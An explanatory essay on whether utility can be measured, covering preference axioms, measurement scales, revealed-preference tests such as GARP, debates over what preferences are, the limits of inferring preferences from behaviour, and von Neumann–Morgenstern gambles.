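# Can Utility Be Observed? Measuring, Modelling and Adding Up Preferences

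## What utility means and what it would take to measure it

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone or how strongly they prefer it. Economists use it to predict what people will buy and how they will respond to a tax. Decision theorists use it to work out which gambles a rational person would accept. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge acts by the total good they produce, need something like it to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Researchers infer utility from choices, answers to questions or signals in the body, since nobody observes it directly. They have long disagreed about whether they are measuring a quantity that exists in people or only summarising what people do.

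A nurse has two job offers. A hospital pays £45,000 a year for 45 hours a week, and a clinic pays £38,000 for 35. She takes the clinic job. An observer now knows that she put the clinic first that day, but not how much better it was for her, whether she ever weighed money and hours on one scale, or whether her gain was larger than the loss to a rival who missed out on the job. A measure of utility is supposed to supply this information.

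### From preferences to numbers

The definition of utility starts from a preference relation, which is the set of facts of the form "this agent ranks A at least as high as B". If the nurse ranks the clinic at least as high as the hospital but not the reverse, she prefers the clinic. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number, and options between which the agent is indifferent get equal numbers.

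Such a function exists only if the preference relation is complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers can be ordered, so any two options with numbers assigned to them can be ranked. Transitivity is necessary because if someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible.

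For a finite list of options, the two properties are also enough. If each option's score is the number of options that the agent ranks no higher than it, the scores reproduce her ranking. With infinitely many options, the two properties may not be enough. Gerard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954. Suppose a worker always takes the job with shorter hours and looks at pay only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive. But if hours and pay can vary continuously, each possible length of week must have its own interval of scores, to separate the better-paid jobs of that length from the worse-paid, and no two intervals may overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction that no other interval contains. There are more possible lengths of week than there are fractions, so no set of scores can reproduce her ranking.

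Whether real people have complete and transitive preferences is a separate question. In a well-known example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function can represent these preferences. Defenders of transitivity usually reply with the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, and after three swaps she has her original stamp back and has lost thirty cents. This is a reason to think that circular preferences are a mistake, provided she keeps paying regardless of her earlier swaps, but it isn't evidence that people lack such preferences.

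A utility function can also be too easy to find. If we assign 1 to the action an agent performs at each moment and 0 to every other action, any agent "maximises utility". Such a function can be made to fit any behaviour after the fact, so it can't be used to predict behaviour. The interesting claim is that a fairly simple function, fitted to some of a person's choices, also predicts the others.

### What the numbers mean

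Suppose the nurse has a third offer, from a school, and ranks the clinic above the school and the school above the hospital. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 1. Whether the difference between the two sets matters depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve information about the things measured, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains.

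| Scale | Permitted changes | What carries information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order only | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | Order and ratios of differences | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Order, differences and ratios | Kelvin, metres |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, so readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales, the step from the second reading to the third is twice the step from the first to the second, so this comparison doesn't depend on which of the two scales is used. The claim that 40 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 20 does depend on the scale, since the ratio of the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit is about 1.5. Their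 ratio is meaningful on the Kelvin scale, where it is about 1.07, because zero on that scale is the absence of thermal energy in classical physics rather than the freezing point of water.

If the nurse's utilities are only ordinal, it makes no sense to ask whether the clinic beats the school by more than the school beats the hospital, but it does if they are on an interval scale. Calling one job "twice as good" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a natural zero.

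One way to get from a ranking to an interval scale, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made precise in the 1940s, uses choices between gambles. Another, due to Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964), uses trade-offs. Suppose the nurse is indifferent between £40,000 for 35 hours and £44,000 for 40 hours, and also between £44,000 for 35 hours and £50,000 for 40 hours. A £4,000 rise and a £6,000 rise have each made up for the same five extra hours. If pay and hours contribute separately to how good a job is, the two rises are worth the same to her, and repeating the exercise marks off equal steps of utility along the pay scale. She only has to report which jobs are equally good. The assumption that pay and hours contribute separately can be tested, because it implies patterns in her other rankings.

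### Three things called utility

So far utility has been an index of preference. The word is older than that use, and at least three ideas now share it.

In its oldest sense, utility is pleasure, or more exactly the balance of pleasure over pain. Psychologists now call this experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, took as his unit of intensity the faintest pleasure a person can notice. A century later the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonometer", an instrument that would record how much pleasure someone felt from moment to moment. Bentham's unit assumes that all barely noticeable steps are the same size. Gustav Fechner made the same assumption in 1860, when he built a scale of sensation out of just noticeable differences. Nobody can lay two sensations end to end like two rods,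 and the physicist Norman Campbell objected that Fechner's successors had shown only that people can put sensations in order.

Vilfredo Pareto, writing around 1900, gave up on pleasure for a similar reason. There was no accurate way to measure amounts of it, so he thought economists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and tried to do without amounts of utility altogether. Earlier economists thought the nurse prefers the clinic because it gives her more utility, but on the newer view the clinic has a higher utility number only because she prefers it. When her preferences are inferred from her choices, the number is her decision utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are also decision utilities, even though they form an interval scale.

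Third, utility can mean a person's good, or how well her life goes for her. Some philosophers identify this with the satisfaction of her preferences, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, few accept that satisfying just any preference is good for her. If the nurse chose the clinic because a recruiter lied to her about night shifts, the clinic may be bad for her even though it ranked highest in her preferences. Her good need not be pleasure either. She might reasonably think that hard work on an intensive care ward would give her a better life than a more enjoyable job.

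People constantly switch between these meanings and add others. The essay *a critique of utility*, reposted on the forum LessWrong, lists pleasure, desire, willingness to pay, reproductive fitness and the work a person would do to get something. It calls the concept "a convenient fiction", arguing that talk of utility treats value as a substance that things contain. Readers replied that voltage isn't a substance either, and nobody calls it fictional. That reply seems right but incomplete, because electricians can check one voltmeter against another, and we still need to say what the equivalent check for utility would be.

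### Unobserved and unmeasurable

Utility, like temperature, cannot be observed directly. People see mercury rise in a tube and infer that the room is warmer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this comparison in 1944, pointing out that temperature too was at first only an ordering, and later gained a unit and then a true zero.

Early thermometer makers faced a problem that Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, made famous among philosophers of science. NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, break it into steps. Scientists want to know a quantity X that they cannot observe, so they infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, using a law that connects the two. But to test the law, they would have to know both X and Y, and they cannot observe X.

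Thermometers filled with different liquids can give different readings at the same temperature. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures. John Dalton objected that the calculation assumed water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which was unproven.

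In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that a trustworthy type of thermometer should at least give consistent readings, so he built several of each type and varied details that ought not to matter. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C, according to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. This ruled out mercury as a standard at high temperatures and required almost no theory of heat. It did not prove that air thermometers give the true temperature, because two types of instrument could each be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3°C. Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for the longer process,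 in which scientists start from standards they cannot fully justify and use them to build better ones, which then correct the originals.

The objection that nobody can observe utility is therefore weak. It is better to ask Regnault's question, which is whether several versions of the same method, differing only in details that should be irrelevant, give the same person the same utilities, and then whether different methods agree with one another. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) recommends the history of temperature as a model for thinking about mental attributes in general. According to the paper, instruments that only ordered hot and cold became distinguishable from instruments that measured differences around 1760, with the work of Joseph Black.

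The comparison with temperature may make utility look easier to measure than it is. Elicitation (any procedure that draws preferences out of an agent, such as a choice, a price or a rating) might change the preferences it is meant to detect, for example through how a question is phrased. Thermometry had some of this trouble too. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then didn't boil until it reached 112.2°C. Experimenters had to learn which conditions to hold fixed before they could rely on the boiling point. It is an open question whether any conditions would hold a preference fixed in the same way.

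### The sceptical argument

The case against a measurable human utility comes in many versions. Its main line has four premises, the third of which its defenders draw from the two before it:

1. Only choices, reports and bodily signals are open to observation.
2. People value several things that share no unit.
3. So no single stable number lies behind their choices.
4. Where someone can fit a number, its unit is a convention, and so is any sum of such numbers across people.

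In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a LessWrong post from no later than early 2010, Kaj Sotala argues mainly for the third. He grants that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle capture a person's preferences, but says the model is misleading. Following the philosopher Tim van Gelder, he objects that utility theories treat values as static, leave out the motives that give rise to them, and ignore deliberation, which wavers and depends on time.

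As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, a psychological model by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend (1993). Suppose option A yields +200 in one state of the world and −200 in another, while B yields −500 and +500. While a person attends to the first state, A looks better, and while she attends to the second, B does. Her attention moves back and forth, support for each option builds up, and she chooses whichever reaches a threshold first. The same person can therefore choose differently on different days. The example gives Sotala less support than he needs, because the payoffs stay fixed and only attention varies. He notices this and adds that real people's valuations change as well. When a commenter pointed out that simple utility models predict much economic behaviour, he agreed that they can be useful as long as people remember they are simplifications.

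Some statisticians put the same doubt more bluntly. Actual preferences may be incoherent, in which case no utility function could produce them all. Many preferences may also not exist until someone asks about them or the person faces a decision. The second point is more radical, because a utility function requires the nurse to have a ranking of every pair of jobs for the question to reveal, even if she doesn't know it in advance. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people often construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that the framing of the question influences what they construct. If that is generally so, varying the question changes the preference itself more than the way it is measured.

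How serious a problem the four premises pose depends on what utility means. The limits on observation matter mainly if it means pleasure, since a choice or a rating is at best a sign of how something feels. They also prevent us from observing a person's good directly. They pose little difficulty for an index of preference, which is only meant to record choices and answers.

The claim that people's values share no unit counts against measuring utility as pleasure if pleasure is itself several things. *A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States* proposes that suffering and joy are separate dimensions, so that a life might be not worth living because of too much suffering or too little joy. The claim also counts against a single measure of a person's good, because health and friendship may not convert into one another at any rate. It is not in itself a problem for an index of preference. The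 nurse's pay and hours had no common unit either, and her trade-offs supplied one. The index has a problem only if incommensurable values leave her unable to rank some pairs of jobs, or make her rank them in circles. David Krantz, one of the founders of modern measurement theory, thought that people with many incommensurable goals act, and should act, as "problem solvers, not maximizers".

The third premise therefore does not follow from the first two. A quantity can exist without being observed, and a person with plural values can still have one consistent ranking. Evidence that choices shift when nothing relevant has changed would support the third premise. It would count most against utility as an index of preference and much less against utility as a person's good. Her choices might change from day to day while the facts about which job would be better for her stay the same.

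The unit of utility is a convention, like the degree Celsius. This is harmless within one person's life, but it becomes a problem when utilities are added across people. Suppose a new rota raises the nurse's utility by 2 and lowers a colleague's by 1, for a total gain of 1. An interval scale allows anyone to multiply the colleague's numbers by 3, which turns the total into a loss of 1. If the numbers only index each person's preferences, neither total is right until someone supplies a rule for matching the two scales. If they stand for pleasure, and pleasures have real intensities that differ from person to person, then there is a correct way to match the scales, and choosing the wrong one would be an error about the two nurses, even if nobody could detect it.

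## Inferring preferences from choices

The easiest way to find out what someone prefers is to watch what she picks. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and deriving the theory of consumer demand from a restriction on purchases alone. Economists now call this restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under it, a shopper who picks basket A when she could have had basket B must not pick B on another occasion when she could have had A.

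The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. With three or more goods, someone can pass every such comparison and still reveal circular preferences, like the stamp collector. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed an axiom that rules out circles of any length, and showed that a consumer who satisfies it behaves as if she were maximising an ordinal utility function. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, notes the irony that a programme meant to remove utility from economics ended up with tools for building utility functions from choices.

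### What a set of purchases must satisfy

On Monday apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and a shopper with £5 buys one kilo of apples and two of pears. On Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys two kilos of apples and one of pears, again for £5. On Monday, Friday's basket would have cost her only £4, and with the pound left over she could have added a third of a kilo of each fruit. If she always likes more fruit better than less, that larger basket is better than Friday's. She passed it over for Monday's basket, so Monday's must be better than Friday's. But the same reasoning at Friday's prices makes Friday's basket better than Monday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can give each basket a higher number than the other. (Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit these purchases and any others.)

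The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, turns this reasoning into a test. If *p*ᵢ is the set of prices on trip *i* and *x*ᵢ is the basket she bought, then *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ is what she spent and *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ is what basket *j* would have cost her that day. Her purchase directly reveals a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ if she could have afforded *x*ⱼ, that is, if *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ. A chain of direct preferences reveals a preference indirectly. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ, directly or indirectly, then on the day she bought *x*ⱼ it cost no more than *x*ᵢ would have. This allows her to be indifferent between two baskets, but not to buy one when a basket she has revealed to be at least as good would have cost less.

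Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all a finite set of purchases has to satisfy. If the purchases pass GARP, some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits them, and if they fail, none does. His proof also shows how to build one. Look for a number *u*ᵢ for each basket and a positive weight λᵢ for each trip such that, for every pair,

*u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ).

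The weight λᵢ converts pounds on trip *i* into utility. The utility of any other basket *x* is the lowest value of *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ·*x* − *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ) across all the trips.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought three kilos of apples and one of pears on Monday, and one of apples and three of pears on Friday. On either day the other basket would have cost £7, so her choices pass the test. Setting both numbers to 5 and both weights to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The resulting function scores a basket by its total cost at Monday's prices or at Friday's, whichever is lower. On each day, the basket she bought scores 5, and no basket she could afford scores more.

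Other functions also fit these two purchases. One raises the weight of each fruit to the power of about 0.37 and adds the results. If apples cost £1 a kilo, pears cost £3 and she has £5 to spend, the first function implies that she will buy no pears, while the power function implies that she will buy a little over half a kilo. But all the functions that fit must share some predictions. If both fruits cost £1 a kilo on Saturday and she has £4, she can afford either of her earlier baskets, so whatever she picks must be at least as good as both. A basket with more than three kilos of apples would have left her with money to spare on Monday, so Monday's purchase shows that she thought it worse than the one she bought. Fewer than one kilo would contradict Friday's purchase in the same way. All these functions therefore imply that she will buy between one and three kilos of apples.

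GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and Afriat later proposed a way to grade the failures. His method multiplies what a shopper spent on each trip by a fraction *e*, and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only if the other basket would have cost no more than that reduced sum. The efficiency index is the largest *e* at which her purchases satisfy GARP. The inconsistent shopper spent £5 each time when the other basket cost £4. If *e* is above 0.8, 5*e* is more than 4, so each basket is still revealed preferred to the other. At 0.8 the reduced budget is exactly £4 and the baskets tie, which GARP allows. Her index is therefore 0.8, and economists would say she wasted as much as a fifth of her money.

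### Testing people for consistency

Passing GARP means little if a careless shopper would pass too. Someone whose income rises while prices stay the same can't fail, however erratically she spends, because she could never have afforded the later basket on the earlier trip. Even the swapped prices make a weak test. A shopper who picks a random point along each day's budget line contradicts herself only if Monday's basket lands in the third of the line that she could also afford on Friday, and Friday's in the third that she could afford on Monday. The chance of both is one in nine, so she passes eight times out of nine without having any preferences. A more powerful test needs more budgets, with lines that cross.

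In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (working paper 2013, journal article 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 budgets to each of 1,182 Dutch adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each round, a computer drew a random line on a graph and the participant clicked on a point along it. Each point divided tokens between two accounts, and the slope of the line set how many tokens in one account she had to give up for an extra token in the other. The fruit shopper faced the same problem, with apples and pears in place of accounts. At the end, the computer chose one round and one of the two accounts, with equal probability for each account, and the participant was paid 25 euro cents for every token in that account.

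The mean efficiency index was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's inconsistencies. Twenty-five budgets give 300 pairs of choices that might conflict, which Choi and colleagues consider enough for a powerful test. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 across 50 budgets. This was a harder test, because extra budgets can add contradictions but can't remove them. Within the Dutch sample, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points below younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points below people on high incomes.

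Consistency is a weak requirement. Someone who always puts every token in the first account scores a perfect 1, since she acts as if she cared only about that account. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so she often gets less than she could for her money by filling the more expensive one. Only 29 participants behaved almost exactly like this. To catch milder versions of the mistake, the researchers added to each person's 25 choices their mirror images, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The inconsistent shopper's two trips are mirror images of this kind. If her fruits were accounts, on Monday she would have paid 5 for an even chance of one token or two, when the same gamble was available for 4. That choice scores 1 alone and 0.8 together with its mirror image. The participants' mean score fell to 0.733 on the combined data.

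The scores also seem to be related to how people fare outside the experiment. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person who ran their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues read this as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. The link barely changed when they tested several other explanations, for example by adding income from earlier years. It is still a correlation, and they did not test whether making people more consistent would make them richer.

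In this simple task with money, a utility function fitted to each person approximates their choices fairly well, which counts against the idea that human choices are too erratic for that. There are two reasons not to conclude much more. With only two goods, any violation of GARP includes two choices that directly contradict each other, so the experiment couldn't detect people whose choices are consistent in every pairwise comparison but form a cycle across three or more options. People may also look consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a confusing task. In that case, as Choi and colleagues point out, the ranking that fits their choices may not be their real one.

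### The function that always fits

One reply about shoppers whose choices violate GARP is that even they maximise something, since a trivial function that assigns 1 to whatever a shopper did and 0 to everything else fits anyone's choices. This doesn't contradict Afriat's theorem, because GARP compares baskets across trips, while the trivial function treats the same basket on different days as different options. For example, it assigns Monday's basket a 1 on Monday and a 0 on Friday. Each option then comes up on only one trip, so no purchase can contradict another.

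For the same reason, we can't use the trivial function to predict one purchase from another. Any ordinary utility function that fits the consistent shopper's trips implies that on Saturday she will buy between one and three kilos of apples, and if she buys four, all of those functions are wrong. The trivial function implies nothing until she has paid and someone fills in the 1. If we knew in advance what she would buy at every possible set of prices, we could write out the whole function beforehand, but it would only copy predictions we already had. It also doesn't allow for mistakes, because if she picks up pears thinking they are apples, her choice still gets a 1.

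A looser form of the reply is that people must respond somehow to every situation, so some function must describe what they do. Leaving chance aside, that's true, but this function maps situations to actions. A utility function ranks outcomes, and a single ranking has to account for what a person does in many different situations. Someone who wants to give up smoking and lights another cigarette has responded to her situation, but it doesn't follow that she values smoking more than stopping.

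Redescribing the options is sometimes justified. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are available, she takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, but they make sense if she likes big apples and is too polite to be seen taking the biggest. A medium apple with a larger one left on the plate is then a different option from a medium apple that is the largest there. Unlike the trivial function, this redescription has implications for other cases, such as that she would take the large apple if she were alone at home.

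A guest's choices at the table don't show whether she is being polite, seeking her host's approval or following a rule she learned as a child. These motives might lead her to behave differently elsewhere and to give different answers if asked.

### Patterns, states of mind or dispositions

Economists disagree about whether her answer would count as evidence because they disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of this view under the name "mindless economics". According to Dietrich and List, they held that choices are the only evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They also wanted theories to represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

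Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences and beliefs are real mental states that help produce choices. They point out that the evidence available to a science grows, as it did when microscopes improved. They add that a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists use the pots and pans they dig up to support theories about how people lived. They also think that research, rather than stipulation, should settle whether people maximise a single function at all.

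Their positive argument is that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. The best theories of decision-making posit something that moves people to act, as a preference does. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories posit are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. So economists should provisionally accept that preferences are real, even if the theories idealise them.

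Dietrich and List give anyone who already accepts the theory of choice a good reason to stop calling preferences a mere bookkeeping device. They don't show that the theory deserves acceptance. Sceptics such as Sotala doubt such theories, and can point to signs that people make up preferences on the spot.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, rejects both positions. He takes a preference to be a disposition, like the solubility of salt. When we call salt soluble, we say that it will dissolve in water, but not how. In his example, Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and turns one down on three later occasions. The first time his gut recoils, the second time he remembers being ill and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit. Tony has the same preference throughout, though a different process produces it each time. Guala also attributes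 preferences to hermit crabs, because crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one, but he doesn't expect human psychology to explain what goes on inside a crab.

On measurement, Guala is closer to Dietrich and List than his title suggests. All three agree that a preference can be at work without anyone knowing the details of the process behind it. They also agree that choices are evidence of preferences, not the preferences themselves, so an observer who records every choice correctly can still infer the wrong preferences.

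### Choices and beliefs

Inferring preferences from choices goes wrong most obviously when people have false beliefs. Daniel Hausman has argued since 2000 that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Guala gives the case of two men who eat at Pizza Bella Napoli on the same evening. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he makes the same choice as Vincent despite having the opposite preference. Similarly, when the nurse whose recruiter lied to her about night shifts took the clinic job, she showed a preference for the job she thought she was getting.

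An observer who knew Tony's beliefs could correct for them. But to work out his beliefs from his behaviour, she would need to know his preferences. If she knows he prefers Vesuvio, his walk to Bella Napoli suggests that he thinks Vesuvio is closed. If she knows he thinks both are open, it suggests that he prefers Bella Napoli. His behaviour alone is evidence only for combinations of beliefs and preferences. Experimenters can reduce the problem by controlling what people know, as Choi and colleagues tried to do, but nobody does this for shoppers in a supermarket.

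Several philosophers have recently defended behaviourism against this and other objections, and Beck replies to them. In one defence, Johanna Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, when she wants to stay calm. To represent her choices with a single ranking, an economist has to rank coffee above tea on ordinary days and tea above coffee before important meetings. Hardly anyone has such a detailed attitude in mind when choosing a drink. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economic models aren't states of mind, and that it is simpler to treat them as patterns in behaviour.

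Beck answers that a preference needn't be conscious or resemble an everyday desire, and could be the whole mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee on one day and tea on another. Suppose we have only seen her on quiet days, when she chooses coffee. The rule that she always ranks coffee above tea summarises those choices perfectly but misdescribes the mechanism. This argument works against a behaviourist who only summarises choices people have actually made. It works less well against one who includes the choices people would make in other circumstances, because that behaviourist can also say the rule is false.

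Thoma's separate answer to the problem of belief is to let economists consider what people believe about their options, as long as they stay silent about motives. On her view, economists should describe an option by the features that would change a person's choice if she believed the option had them. Beck objects that a feature changes her choice only because her preferences respond to it, so the description still depends on her motives. But if the two approaches need exactly the same information, and a researcher can get it by changing a feature and seeing what people do, then the behaviourist has given up very little in practice.

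Someone who equates preferences with choices has more trouble with explanation. Economists say that people choose things because they prefer them, which explains nothing if the preference is just the choice. Kate Vredenburgh has suggested a way out based on a popular account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. On this view, a person's choice in one case might help to explain her choice in another. Beck replies that if somebody jogged a woman's hand so that she picked up tea instead of coffee, and nothing else about her changed, we would have no reason to expect her to take tea the next time. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them. That seems right, and it doesn't affect the mathematics of revealed preference. Beck is happy for economists to keep using GARP and Afriat's theorem, provided they also use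 evidence other than choices.

### Preferences and decision procedures

Even if we knew what someone would do in every possible situation, we couldn't infer her preferences without knowing how she gets from preferences to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees the policy, *p*(*R*), and wants to recover *R*. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

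The nurse who takes the clinic job might like short hours and be good at getting what she likes, or she might hate short hours and choose as badly as she can. A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* behave identically in every situation, because the action that scores highest on *R* scores lowest on −*R*. She might also have no goals and be following a script. Asking her doesn't solve the problem on its own, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who acts against her preferences might misreport them too.

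Even when a shopper's purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), they can't establish which end of her utility scale is the good end. Afriat's method finds a utility function by assuming that she buys the basket she likes best. If we flip the sign of every utility value and assume that she buys the basket she likes least, the function fits her purchases equally well. The zero and unit of the scale are conventions, but its direction is a substantive claim about her preferences.

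The perverse nurse can't be dismissed as a needlessly complicated hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann use a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A program that specifies both a planner and a reward function needs only a short addition to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. One has a planner that ignores rewards and follows her policy as a script. Another combines the trivial function with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The perverse version of any sensible hypothesis is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

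The sensible hypothesis is probably longer than the absurd ones. People will pay more for chocolate or wine after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate. A full record of behaviour includes this fact, but it doesn't show that paying more is a mistake rather than a taste for paying more. An account of what people really want has to add that judgement and thousands of others like it, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

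Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about absurd and perverse pairs for any programming language in which basic steps, such as picking the largest number from a list, take little code. They need this condition because any chosen hypothesis could be the shortest in a contrived language. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible hypothesis is more complex. In support, they note that people in different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and that individuals sometimes change their minds.

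Yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and roughly how sensible they are, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the perverse nurse, but researchers who rely on it will misread people who make systematic mistakes, because they will take a repeated mistake for a preference. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't cover evidence about how people reach decisions, which Dietrich and List would like economists to use. Such evidence could help only if researchers could tell from the process itself whether a person was pursuing an outcome or avoiding it.

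## Measuring utility with gambles

Purchases can at best show how a person ranks their options. To measure the differences in utility between those options, von Neumann and Morgenstern used the chance of winning a gamble, which an experimenter can raise or lower by known amounts.

Suppose a woman can choose between £40 for sure and a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. If the chance of winning is 90 per cent, she gambles, and if it is 20 per cent, she takes the £40. At 60 per cent she is indifferent. If we give £100 a utility of 1 and £0 a utility of 0, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble, and health economists use a version of it to value states of illness.

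### How the axioms produce a number

Anyone could assign the number 0.6 to £40 by definition, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows when we can also use that number to predict her other choices. In the usual modern version, her preferences must satisfy four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are familiar, but they now apply to gambles as well as sure things.

The third axiom, continuity, requires that if she prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing, some mixture of £100 and nothing is exactly as good to her as £40. This sounds harmless until the worst outcome is terrible. Someone who prefers £2 to £1 and £1 to death must accept some tiny risk of death for the extra pound. (People who cross a busy road to save a pound do accept one.)

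The fourth axiom, independence, is the most important. If she likes A at least as much as B, she must like a 30 per cent chance of A at least as much as a 30 per cent chance of B, provided the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The argument for it is that the shared part is equally likely whichever gamble she picks, so it can't give her a reason to favour either.

Independence lets us replace a prize with anything she considers equally good. Suppose we offer her a coin toss for £40 or nothing. The £40 is as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of £100, so the toss is as good as half that chance, or 30 per cent. (This assumes that she cares only about the overall odds, not about how many stages the gamble has.) We get the same number by weighting utilities by their probabilities: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Any gamble on sums between nothing and £100 reduces in this way to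 a single chance of £100, and she prefers the gamble that reduces to the larger chance, which means that she maximises expected utility. Her one answer about £40 therefore implies that she would prefer a 35 per cent chance of £100 to the coin toss.

Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, describes a test of whether someone maximises expected utility, which the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1948. Suppose £40 is as good to a person as a 60 per cent chance of £100, and £100 is as good to her as a 20 per cent chance of £1,000. Then £40 must be as good to her as a 12 per cent chance of £1,000, because 12 is 60 per cent of 20. If she prefers one to the other, she isn't maximising expected utility.

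The scores of 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we instead score getting nothing as 20 and getting £100 as 70, £40 scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50. On both scales, the step from nothing to £40 is one and a half times the step from £40 to £100. Squaring the original scores would keep their order, but £40 would then score 0.36, while the gamble she finds equally good would still average 0.6. Only the changes that an interval scale permits keep the scores in line with her choices between gambles.

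### What the number means

The woman's 0.6 describes which risks she will take. If she cared only about average winnings, she would gamble at any chance above 40 per cent. She requires 60, so economists would call her risk-averse. Perhaps the first £40 would pay an urgent bill and she has less need of the next £60. Or perhaps every pound is worth the same to her and she dislikes taking chances. Her answer is the same in both cases, so the standard gamble can't distinguish them.

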